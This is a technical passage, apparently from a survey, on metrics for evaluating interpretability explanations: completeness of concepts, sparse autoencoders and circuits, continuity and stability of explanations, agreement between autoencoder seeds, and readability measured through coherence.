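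Their main experiment used artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, of which only five determined the correct labels. They searched for five directions that together gave high completeness, while encouraging each direction to match a group of similar image patches. Participants then looked at the patches closest to each direction and named the shape they had in common. With this method, participants identified all five relevant shapes on average, compared with 3.9 for principal component analysis (PCA), 3.8 for a clustering method and 3.0 for ACE, an earlier method of finding concepts. Each method had only eight participants, but the gap is large. The experiment also tests correctness, because it was known which shapes determined the labels.

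Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive. Appending phrases typical of the most critical concept lowered the average score for "positive" from 0.52 to 0.10, so the concept did affect the output. But the classifier only has to choose between two answers. Its activations might also encode the film's genre or the reviewer's style, and the four concepts could omit both without lowering the completeness score.

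The formula also compares accuracies instead of individual predictions. If the original model and the concept-based version are each right 90% of the time but make different mistakes, they could disagree on up to 20% of inputs and still give a completeness of 1. Evaluators should therefore also report how often the two models agree. They should also test as many random directions as there are concepts, because a large enough set of random directions may preserve most of the information without corresponding to any concept.

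Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, connect this measure to reconstruction. They prove that

$$\text{MCE} \le \text{FE} \le L \cdot \text{RE}$$

RE is the error in the rebuilt activations, and FE is the resulting error in the model's output. MCE is the smallest output error that any predictor could achieve from the concepts. $L$ is the largest factor by which the remaining layers can magnify a change in the activations. Perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees perfect concept completeness, but a good reconstruction may guarantee little. If $L$ is 100, a reconstruction error of 0.1 is compatible with an output error of 10. Conversely, a poor reconstruction may have lost only information that the output does not need.

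### Rebuilding the activations

For a sparse autoencoder, the standard measure of completeness is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert a - \bar{a} \rVert^2}$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $\hat{a}$ is its reconstruction and $\bar{a}$ is the mean activation. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The measure depends on the features' values and directions but not on their labels, so a dictionary could explain 99% of the variance even if its labels were vague or wrong.

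To find out whether the missing part matters to the model, evaluators substitute the reconstruction for the activation and let the model continue. They then measure how much the cross-entropy rises. This is the model's usual training loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Some papers instead report the share of the loss recovered, as *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) does alongside the increase itself:

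$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

$L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. Comparing against this loss makes the reconstruction look good, because zeroing a whole layer's output can ruin the model's predictions. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 11.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.4. The loss recovered is 95%, but the increase of 0.4 over the original loss means that the probability of the correct token has typically fallen by a third.

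Even a small share of unexplained variance can matter, because how much part of a representation varies may have little to do with how much the model relies on it. For example, suppose an activation has two independent entries, with variances of 99 and 1, and only the second determines whether the model refuses a request. A reconstruction that kept the first entry and replaced the second with its mean would explain 99% of the variance but lose all the information that determines refusal.

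Real models are sometimes this lopsided. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on ten language models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers lay along a single direction. The cause is a few enormous values, concentrated at a few tokens, which are mostly independent of what the text is about. If this direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction (FVU, or 1 − FVE) splits into two parts:

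$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{main}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

The autoencoders rebuilt the main direction almost perfectly, so $\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \text{FVU}_{\text{total}}/(1 - w)$. With $w = 0.99$, an overall error of 0.2% means the autoencoders missed 20% of the remaining variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

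Published dictionaries have the problem to varying degrees. The error outside the main direction was typically about twice the overall error for Gemma Scope 2, and about 99 times for Qwen Scope. Qwen Scope's gap nearly vanished when Delisle and Tan left out roughly the largest 0.8% of activations, approximating a filter the developers had used in training. A reported FVE is therefore hard to interpret unless the authors state which activations they excluded and whether they normalized the rest. Reporting the FVE without the main direction would also help.

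Other results show that a reconstruction can be better despite missing more variance. *ReSAE* (2026) describes autoencoders that explain less variance than standard ones but preserve the model's loss better when they replace several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six autoencoders at one location in Gemma-3 1B. Across three tasks, unexplained variance had almost no correlation (−0.11 to −0.01) with how often adding up the effects of individual features gave the wrong direction for their joint effect.

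The missing part can even be harmful to the model. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), the model predicted text slightly better from the reconstruction than from its own activations, because the autoencoder had removed a component that made its predictions worse. An explanation of the original model should cover its mistakes too. A measure such as KL divergence, which compares the model's output probabilities before and after the substitution, detects any change, including an improvement.

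### What the reconstruction leaves out

If the residual, $a - \hat{a}$, were random noise, there would be little left to explain. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by using linear regression to predict the residual from the activation. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the dictionary, and usually 70% to 95% of the variation in its size. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the errors are systematic.

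The linearly predictable part of the residual probably includes ordinary features that the dictionary has not yet learned, and it shrinks as dictionaries grow. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, the rest of the residual stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. A new autoencoder trained on this remainder alone reconstructed it poorly and learned features that were harder to interpret. But both parts raised the model's loss in proportion to their size, so the remainder is not just harmless noise.

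*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the idea that general-purpose dictionaries have too little capacity to cover every kind of text. Dictionaries trained only on clinical text left a smaller residual on such text than general-purpose ones did, and less of that residual was linearly predictable. Because this improvement came from specializing, a completeness figure should always be reported with the kind of text it applies to.

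Nobody knows whether larger dictionaries would eventually explain everything. Gao and colleagues fitted the error with a curve that falls toward a constant above zero, and the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes the origin of that constant as unresolved. One suggestion is that some concepts lie along curves, such as a circle for the days of the week, which straight directions can only approximate. But the review notes that curvature alone does not prove the error must stay above some positive level, since adding directions can keep improving the approximation. It also warns that researchers use "dark matter", the popular name for the residual, for several different quantities, so published figures are often not comparable.

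### Circuits under matching removals

A circuit is a set of neurons, attention heads (components that move information between tokens) or other model parts that supposedly carries out a task. To test one, researchers usually keep its parts running and replace the values of all other parts with their averages. If the circuit still performs like the full model, they call it faithful.

A faithful circuit can still omit parts that the model uses. Suppose the letters in the small model from the deletion tests, $s = 0.6\,[a \text{ or } b] + 0.4\,c$, are parts of a network that also has an unused part $d$. The circuit {a, c} scores 1, the same as the full model, but it omits $b$, which the full model contains as a backup for $a$.

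Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed a test that exposes such omissions. Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the performance on the task. For every set $K$ of parts in the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

should be small. In other words, removing the same parts from the circuit and the model should have the same effect. Removing $a$ lowers the circuit {a, c} to 0.4 but leaves the model at 1, so the incompleteness score is 0.6.

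By this test, the whole model is a perfectly complete circuit, so Wang and colleagues added a requirement of minimality. For every part $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other parts for which

$$\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$$

is large. Completeness detects missing parts, while minimality detects unnecessary ones. Allowing $K$ to contain other parts matters because of backups such as $a$ and $b$, where removing one has an effect only once the other is gone.

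| Circuit | Score of circuit alone | Largest incompleteness score | Minimality score of least necessary part |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| {a, b, c, d} | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues applied the tests to a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured performance by how much higher the model scored "Mary" than "John". The full model's average margin was 3.56, and the circuit's was within 0.46 of that, so the circuit is 87% faithful. When they disabled all the heads that normally copy the correct name, the margin fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

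A simpler circuit without these backups was even closer to the full model, with a difference of 0.1, so it would have scored better on faithfulness alone despite the known omission. Tests that removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, while the larger one passed these tests.

The larger circuit still failed a harder test. A circuit has too many subsets to try them all, so Wang and colleagues also built sets by repeatedly adding the head that most increased the incompleteness score. This search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin, so the circuit was still missing something important that the easier tests had not detected. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) removes only whole classes of heads, so it could miss the same kind of gap.

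Many later papers use a cheaper test, which removes the entire circuit and checks whether the model can still do the task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define completeness as

$$\frac{F(M \setminus C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

where $F(\varnothing)$ is the performance with every part replaced by its average. The best value is 0, so a paper that reports a "completeness of 0.05" under this definition is reporting a success. The circuit {a, c} gets 0.6, because $b$ still works after the circuit is gone.

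This test can miss omitted parts when the behavior depends on several parts working together. If a model needs both $a$ and $b$, removing $a$ alone destroys the behavior, so the circuit {a} gets a perfect 0 despite omitting $b$. Running {a} by itself reveals the problem, so the removal test should always accompany a test of faithfulness. The original test handles this case on its own because $K$ can be the empty set.

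Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace the omissions to how researchers search for circuits. Most methods run the model on a normal input, swap in values from an altered one, and keep any connection whose replacement changes the output. This finds connections that must work together but can miss backup connections. The reverse search runs the model on the altered input and restores normal values one at a time. It finds the backups but can miss connections that must work together. Chen and colleagues combined both searches on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing the resulting circuits damaged the model more than removing same-sized circuits found by the usual search, and the two kinds were about equally faithful.

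### What completeness costs in length

Covering more of a representation usually makes the explanation longer. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) measures this by training sparse autoencoders with 8,192 features on embeddings of images and captions and allowing 32, 64 or 128 features to be active at once.

| Embedding model | Residual with 32 active | With 64 | With 128 | Reduction from 32 to 128 |
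|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base (text) | 0.188 | 0.162 | 0.135 | 28% |
| Gemma-3-1B (text) | 0.277 | 0.234 | 0.201 | 27% |
| DINOv2-base (images) | 0.392 | 0.348 | 0.301 | 23% |
| F2LLM-4B (text) | 0.304 | 0.285 | 0.274 | 10% |

If each label is ten words long, going from 32 to 128 active features lengthens the description of one embedding from 320 words to 1,280. The extra features shrink the residual by about a quarter in most of these cases, but by only a tenth in the last.

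The size of the dictionary can matter much less than the number of active features. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies embeddings that summarize satellite data for each point on a map. With 16 active features, increasing the dictionary from 512 to 2,048 features changed the explained variance by less than 0.01. Learning the decoder directions mattered far more. For one set of embeddings, trained dictionaries left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, while a dictionary with frozen directions left 22%. Since untrained directions still explained 78% of the variance, a figure of that size is weak evidence that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

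A circuit's size can depend heavily on which parts it is built from. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. Circuits built from neurons inside the model's feed-forward layers were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those layers' outputs. With a better method of ranking neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Since adding parts tends to improve both scores, a fair comparison holds size constant. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random circuits of the same size, and each of the 75 beat all 100.

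## Testing continuity without rewarding explanations that never change

An explanation is hard to rely on if it changes completely when the model's activity has barely changed, even if it looks right for one input. Continuity tests check for such jumps. They take little computation, but a method that gives the same explanation every time gets a perfect score, so a good score means little without a second test.

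### Continuity, consistency and robustness

Continuity is the degree to which similar things get similar explanations, while consistency is the degree to which the same thing gets the same explanation each time. Both differ from the model's robustness, which is how little its output changes when the input changes slightly.

Suppose a little noise makes an image classifier switch its output from "dog" to "cat". The model is not robust, and a correct explanation has to change with the output. A method that kept highlighting the evidence for "dog" would seem more stable but be wrong. Nauta and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the output has stayed the same before comparing explanations. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) likewise warns that stability measures can mislead when the model is not smooth.

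The model also affects how stable a method looks. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) introduces a way of making importance maps and proves that the maps for two inputs can differ by at most $4L(\varepsilon + r)$. Here $L$ limits how fast the model's output can change, $r$ is the largest distance allowed between the inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the region the method examines around each one. A smoother model has a smaller $L$, which makes this bound tighter. The stability of two methods can therefore be compared fairly only if both explain the same model.

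### The local Lipschitz estimate

The best-known measure comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. It divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the largest result among nearby inputs:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

Here $e(x)$ is the explanation of input $x$, written as a list of numbers. The measure uses only nearby inputs because very different inputs need not have similar explanations.

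Suppose the input $x = (1, 2)$ has importance scores $(0.6, 0.4)$, and its neighbor $x' = (1.1, 2)$ has scores $(0.3, 0.8)$. The explanations differ by $(0.3, -0.4)$, which has length 0.5, and the inputs differ by 0.1, so the ratio is 5. Another neighbor, $(1, 2.2)$, has scores $(0.6, 0.5)$ and a ratio of 0.5. The estimate is the larger ratio, 5.

A search that missed the first neighbor would have reported 0.5, so a fair comparison of methods requires equally thorough searches. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) uses Bayesian optimization to search for the worst neighbor without gradients. There is no universal passing value for the estimate, because a reasonable value depends on the application and the scale of the importance scores. Multiplying every score by ten would raise the estimate from 5 to 50 without changing what the explanation means.

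### Why distance belongs in activation space

A continuity test for explanations of a learned representation should judge how close two inputs are by their activations rather than their text. The phrases "the river bank" and "the savings bank" differ by one word, but a language model's activations at "bank" may be far apart, in which case the explanations should differ too. Two paraphrases with no words in common may have nearly the same activation and should then get nearly the same explanation, but a test that only makes small changes to the text would never compare them.

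In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) describe a small network that separates two rings of points. They moved some points slightly, and the network still classified them all correctly. But some of the moved points had embeddings far from the original point's embedding and close to those of the other class. The network was processing these points differently, even though the inputs had barely changed and the predicted classes were the same.

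They therefore proposed relative representation stability:

$$\text{RRS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{e(x) - e(x')}{e(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\left( \left\lVert \dfrac{a(x) - a(x')}{a(x)} \right\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min} \right)}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The divisions inside the bars apply to each entry separately. The maximum covers nearby inputs that the model puts in the same class. Despite the name, a high value means the explanation is unstable.

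In the example above, the importance scores changed by 50% and 100%, so the numerator is about 1.12. If the activation moved from $(2, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$, it changed by the same percentages, so RRS is 1. If it moved only to $(2.02, 1)$, RRS is about 112. The Lipschitz ratio is 5 in both cases, although the relative change in the explanation matches that of the model's activation in the first case and is far larger in the second.

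Relative input stability instead divides by the change in the input, and relative output stability divides by the change in the model's output scores. The output version is useful when the activations are inaccessible, but it misses any information in the activations that doesn't affect the output.

Agarwal and colleagues compared seven methods, including one that assigned importance at random, on three datasets about credit, bail and income. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the input, was the most stable, by 12.7% on average.

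That lead may come partly from the averaging. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is at most the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. Doubling the noise halves this bound whether or not the explanation becomes more accurate, and with enough noise the explanation hardly depends on the input.

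Later researchers have mostly applied these measures to predictions. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024) uses all three for a model that recognizes human activities from skeleton movements, and needs separate input scores for joints, velocities and bones. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) includes them in a review of stability measures.

Percentage changes work poorly for sparse autoencoders, because most feature values are zero and a percentage change from zero is undefined. A simple alternative is to divide the length of the change vector by the length of the original vector, for both the explanation and the activation.

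### When a small change alters the concepts

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* studies networks that explain their own predictions through concepts. It measures how much an explanation changes relative to the change in concept values instead of pixels. It also shows that even minimal input noise visibly changes the explanations from popular methods.

Sparse autoencoders can produce such jumps because many keep only the $k$ largest feature values, a design called TopK. Suppose $k = 1$, the "rhyme" feature has the value 0.51 and the "animal" feature has the value 0.50. A tiny change in the activation could make "animal" the larger value, and the explanation would switch from "rhyme" to "animal" although the activation still holds almost equal amounts of both. Real dictionaries keep more features, but the same thing can happen to the last feature on the list.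 Also listing the features just below the cut-off would show the reader that little had changed.

Text also makes it harder to find suitable neighbors, because words can't be changed by small amounts. An evaluator can add a little noise to the activation itself, but this may produce an activation that no real text would. Searching a large collection of texts for pairs of activations that are already close is safer. For free-text descriptions, neighboring tokens are another source of comparisons.

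### The constant-explanation trap

Dembinsky and colleagues warn about a method that reports the same concept for every input. It gets a perfect score on each measure because the numerator of every fraction above is zero. Milder versions of this problem are more likely in practice. If 95% of every description is standard wording, for example, any two descriptions will look similar.

The remedy is to also test whether different activations receive different explanations. Nauta and colleagues list several such tests under contrastivity. One, taken from Honegger, requires instances from different populations to have dissimilar explanations. Another trains a classifier to recover the right category from the explanation alone, which is impossible if all the explanations are the same. Adversarial attacks can also serve as a test. When a tiny change to the input flips the model's answer, the explanation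 should change too.

An evaluator can compare explanations for pairs of nearby activations and for pairs of activations from unrelated texts. The invented figures below give the share of claims that differ between the two explanations in a pair.

| Method | Close pairs | Unrelated pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text every time | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
| Mostly standard wording | 4% | 5% | 0.8 |
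| Informative and continuous | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |
| Random text | 90% | 90% | 1 |

On close pairs alone, the two least informative methods that avoid random text score best. The ratio of the two columns distinguishes the informative method from the others, and rescaling the measure of difference doesn't change it. The evaluator should report both columns as well as the ratio, because a small denominator makes the ratio unreliable.

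The unrelated pairs need to differ in something the explanation is meant to describe. If a method is meant to describe only the topic of a text, it should give the same explanation for a recipe in French and its English translation, even if their activations are far apart. A method can pass both parts of the test and still be incorrect, since the earlier method that always swaps "dog" and "cat" would pass.

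### Neuron labels and the data behind them

A neuron's label depends on the probing dataset, which is the set of images or texts used to find the label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how far the label can be trusted and whether it would stay the same with a different dataset. The second question concerns consistency more than continuity, because the neuron itself doesn't change.

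They start from the observation that labeling a neuron is roughly machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that matches given labels, while labeling searches for a concept that matches a given neuron. This lets them borrow results about how well performance on a sample predicts performance on new data. If $s$ measures how well a concept fits the neuron over all possible data, $\hat{c}$ is the concept that fits best on the probing dataset, and $c^*$ is the one that truly fits best, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

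$$s(\hat{c}) \ge s(c^*) - 2r$$

If the measure of fit is accuracy, then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of candidate concepts and $n$ the number of images. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is about 0.023. The chosen label's accuracy is then at most 4.6 percentage points below the best available, with 95% confidence. Halving this gap takes four times as many images.

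For recall, only images that show the concept count toward $n$. If a concept appears in 10 of the 10,000 images, $r$ rises to 0.73 and the guarantee is almost useless. In simulations with a concept that appeared once in 1,000 images, recall and AUC were much less reliable than precision and IoU, and accuracy stabilized fastest.

Choosing accuracy for that reason would be a mistake. If a neuron fires on 1% of images, a label for something that never appears is 99% accurate, and accuracy failed both of the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues described earlier. The guarantee shows only that a score would stay about the same on more data of the same kind, not that it measures the right thing or that the candidates include a good label.

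To measure stability, Yan and colleagues bootstrap 100 new datasets by sampling images from the original with replacement. They use each dataset to label the neuron and count how often each label appears. They then add labels to a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for a chosen share of the runs, such as 95%. If the desired label is among the candidates and fits better than every other by some margin, they can also put a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the desired label.

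They applied this procedure to two labeling methods, CLIP-Dissect and NetDissect, on three image networks.

| Method and result | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect: share of runs giving the most common label | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| NetDissect: share of runs giving the most common label | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |
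| NetDissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |

NetDissect is the more stable method on two networks but clearly the less stable on the third, so a stability figure from one network may not apply to another. On ConvNeXt-Base, a single run of NetDissect usually gives a label other than the most common one across runs.

The procedure counts only exact matches, which can make labels look less stable than they are. When Yan and colleagues labeled one neuron using datasets of four sizes, they got "merchandising", "slogan" and, twice, "signage", which would count as three different labels despite their related meanings. The scores can also make a method look better than it is, since one that labeled every neuron "object" would reach 100%. And because all 100 datasets come from the same collection, the procedure doesn't test whether labels would stay the same with, say,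 medical scans instead of everyday photographs.

The extra computation is modest if the program calculates the activations once and reuses them. With about 1,200 candidate concepts, 100 runs of CLIP-Dissect took about 30% longer than one. But with 20,000 candidates, the repeated labeling took longer than computing the activations.

### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If its features were the model's true units of meaning, changing the seed should make little difference. An appendix to *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to a change of seed, based on two seeds.

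Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement in larger dictionaries. Because features have no fixed order, they paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. By this standard, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42%.

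Training more dictionaries helped only a little. With nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. A single dictionary can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

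In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should report it routinely. They pair the features in a similar way and average the absolute cosine similarities. For TopK dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M, the average was about 0.80, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. Features with similar directions also had labels with similar meanings.

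The 0.80 is an average similarity and the 42% is the share of features above a threshold, so both can be correct. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half the size and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears across runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which fire less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words.

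In the same test on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost all of the stability disappeared, although the labels could still score well. Measuring agreement between seeds therefore detects a problem that label scores often miss.

More stable dictionaries are less complete, at least when trained in the usual way. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active features from 32 to 80, explained variance rose from 0.862 to 0.902, but the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50%. An older design without TopK had 81% stable features but explained only 0.833 of the variance. The researchers avoided this trade-off by pooling features from many runs and building a new dictionary from those that recurred most often.

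Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. In dictionaries for Pythia-70M, 64% of features were stable across three seeds when 64 features were active at once, 56% when 128 were active, and 3% when 256 were active. With 64 active, a simple classifier using six statistics from one run separated stable from unstable features with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how closely other features' directions surrounded a feature's own. Features with crowded directions reappeared more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated ones to be more stable.

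The classifier worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 its AUC was 0.41, worse than chance, but rescaling the statistics for that model raised it to 0.77.

In the experiments by Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues, runs with different seeds used the same data in the same order. The results therefore show only the effect of the starting weights, and agreement would probably be lower if the data varied too.

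### Fault or several valid explanations

Whether disagreement between runs is a fault depends on what we claim about the explanation. One person can describe every position in a field by its distance north and east, and another by its distance northeast and northwest. Both descriptions are complete and correct, although they share no direction. If each person claimed that their directions were the only correct ones, at least one would be wrong.

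Something similar seems to happen in sparse autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features rarely reappear from run to run, but together they span nearly the same subspace each time. In an artificial dataset where 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane, the dictionaries recovered the plane but divided it into different features each time. They recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but it may not account for all of them in real models.

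Giving a dictionary more features than it needs can have the same effect. When Song and colleagues used 160 features to represent 80 true ones, a dictionary's average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but two such dictionaries had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Several candidates could represent the same true feature well, and different runs produced different ones.

Other disagreements come from the training method. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes some of the instability to the encoder and decoder learning separately, and reports much better agreement between seeds after linking them. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a procedure that calculates the best sparse combination for each activation separately, and recovers the true features of artificial data almost perfectly. If a better procedure makes runs agree without reducing accuracy, the earlier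 disagreement was at least partly caused by the training method.

A higher agreement score does not always mean that the procedure is better, because the setup can build in the agreement, as happens with constant explanations. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a stability of only about 0.5 for ordinary TopK dictionaries on an image model, and proposes a constraint that raises it. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that the constrained dictionaries all began from the same starting directions, so they agreed before training started. When the starting points differed, the ordinary dictionaries stabilized faster.

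Explanations that disagree are also not necessarily equally valid. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to obey physical equations. Dictionaries trained on the same network from different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, which the paper attributes to equally valid ways of dividing up the same representation. Its evidence is that the features with a causal effect were concentrated to a similar degree across separately trained networks. This doesn't directly show that different dictionaries for the same network are equally good.

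The evaluator can check more directly by putting both explanations through the same tests of correctness and completeness. If one fails, the disagreement has exposed an error. If both pass and their labels pick out the same inputs, they differ only in wording. If the labels pick out different inputs, the evaluator can test whether the directions in one dictionary can rebuild those in the other. If they can, a claim about the subspace is justified, but a claim that the model uses one particular direction within it needs further evidence.

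## Measuring readability without mistaking it for truth

Two explanations can pass the same tests of correctness and completeness and still differ in how easy they are to understand. Evaluators often judge this by impression, which is risky because a false explanation is easy to believe when it is well written. It is better to measure each part of readability on its own, then check separately whether readers can use the explanation to predict what the network does.

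### Four parts and a measure for each

| Part | Measure | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words or characters in the whole explanation | The words may be ones that nobody knows |
| Familiar units | Share of features that match a concept people have already named | The match may be loose |
| Coherence | How well the examples grouped under one concept belong together | The label may describe them wrongly |
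| Clear wording | How often separate readers, given only the label, sort new examples the same way | All the readers may be applying a false label |

Length is the easiest part of readability to measure, but the count should include everything the reader has to take in, such as the labels of all the active features.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) measures familiarity by matching the features of image models to human-annotated concepts. It checks the matches with pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, since a feature matched to that attribute should respond to the change. Very large dictionaries sometimes did worse on this check, and medium-sized ones gave the best results. A feature without a match may still represent something familiar that the annotators did not list.

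The wording measure detects vague labels like "pizza and related food items", which readers will apply differently. The next section covers writing defects specific to free-text descriptions of activations.

### Estimating readability from coherence

Coherence is the most thoroughly tested of the four. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, asked whether a program could use coherence to estimate how readable a concept is. They define a concept as anything that turns an activation into a single value, such as a neuron, a sparse autoencoder feature or a direction found by training a classifier. They assume that people can easily understand a concept if the words that activate it most have something in common.

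The program runs the model on a large body of text and finds the tokens on which the concept is most active. It then removes the surrounding words one at a time to see which of them affect the concept's value most. For the output side, it makes this concept highly active and the others inactive, and records which tokens the model then favors. Finally, it compares the tokens in each list in pairs. The most successful of four similarity measures, EmbCos, is the cosine similarity of the two tokens' embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$:

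$$\mu(i,j) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i \rVert\,\lVert e_j \rVert}$$

Two older measures, UCI and UMass, count how often two words occur together. One feature responded to compass directions such as "north" and "eastern". It ranked first of 200 concepts for input coherence under EmbCos but 172nd under UCI, because a text that mentions one direction often doesn't mention another.

Three people with a high-school level of English rated the same 200 concepts from the small language model Pythia-70M, half of them neurons and half sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, they saw ten sentences with the activations marked, the 20 tokens that affected it most and the 20 tokens it promoted. They had five minutes to rate its input side and its output side from 1 to 5. Their instructions were to look for a shared topic, a shared grammatical role or a shared form, such as all being suffixes.

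Li and colleagues then tested the measures themselves, with methods from measurement theory, which psychologists use to check questionnaires. The first requirement is reliability, meaning that a measure gives similar results when repeated. They computed every score twice and required a correlation of at least 0.9 between the two sets. They also computed the scores on ten separate batches of text and compared the batches with Cronbach's alpha:

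$$\alpha = \frac{J}{J-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_{\text{all}}^2}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the number of batches, $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the concepts' scores on batch $j$, and $\sigma_{\text{all}}^2$ is the variance of their summed scores. If two batches give identical scores, the sum has four times the variance of either batch, so $\alpha = 1$. If the batches are unrelated, the sum has twice the variance, so $\alpha = 0$. UCI and UMass fell below the required 0.9. A GPT-4 simulation score of the kind Bills and colleagues introduced failed the repeat test because GPT-4's outputs vary from run to run.

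The human ratings were fairly reliable, with Kendall's tau ranging from 0.72 to 0.81. Kendall's tau is the share of concept pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

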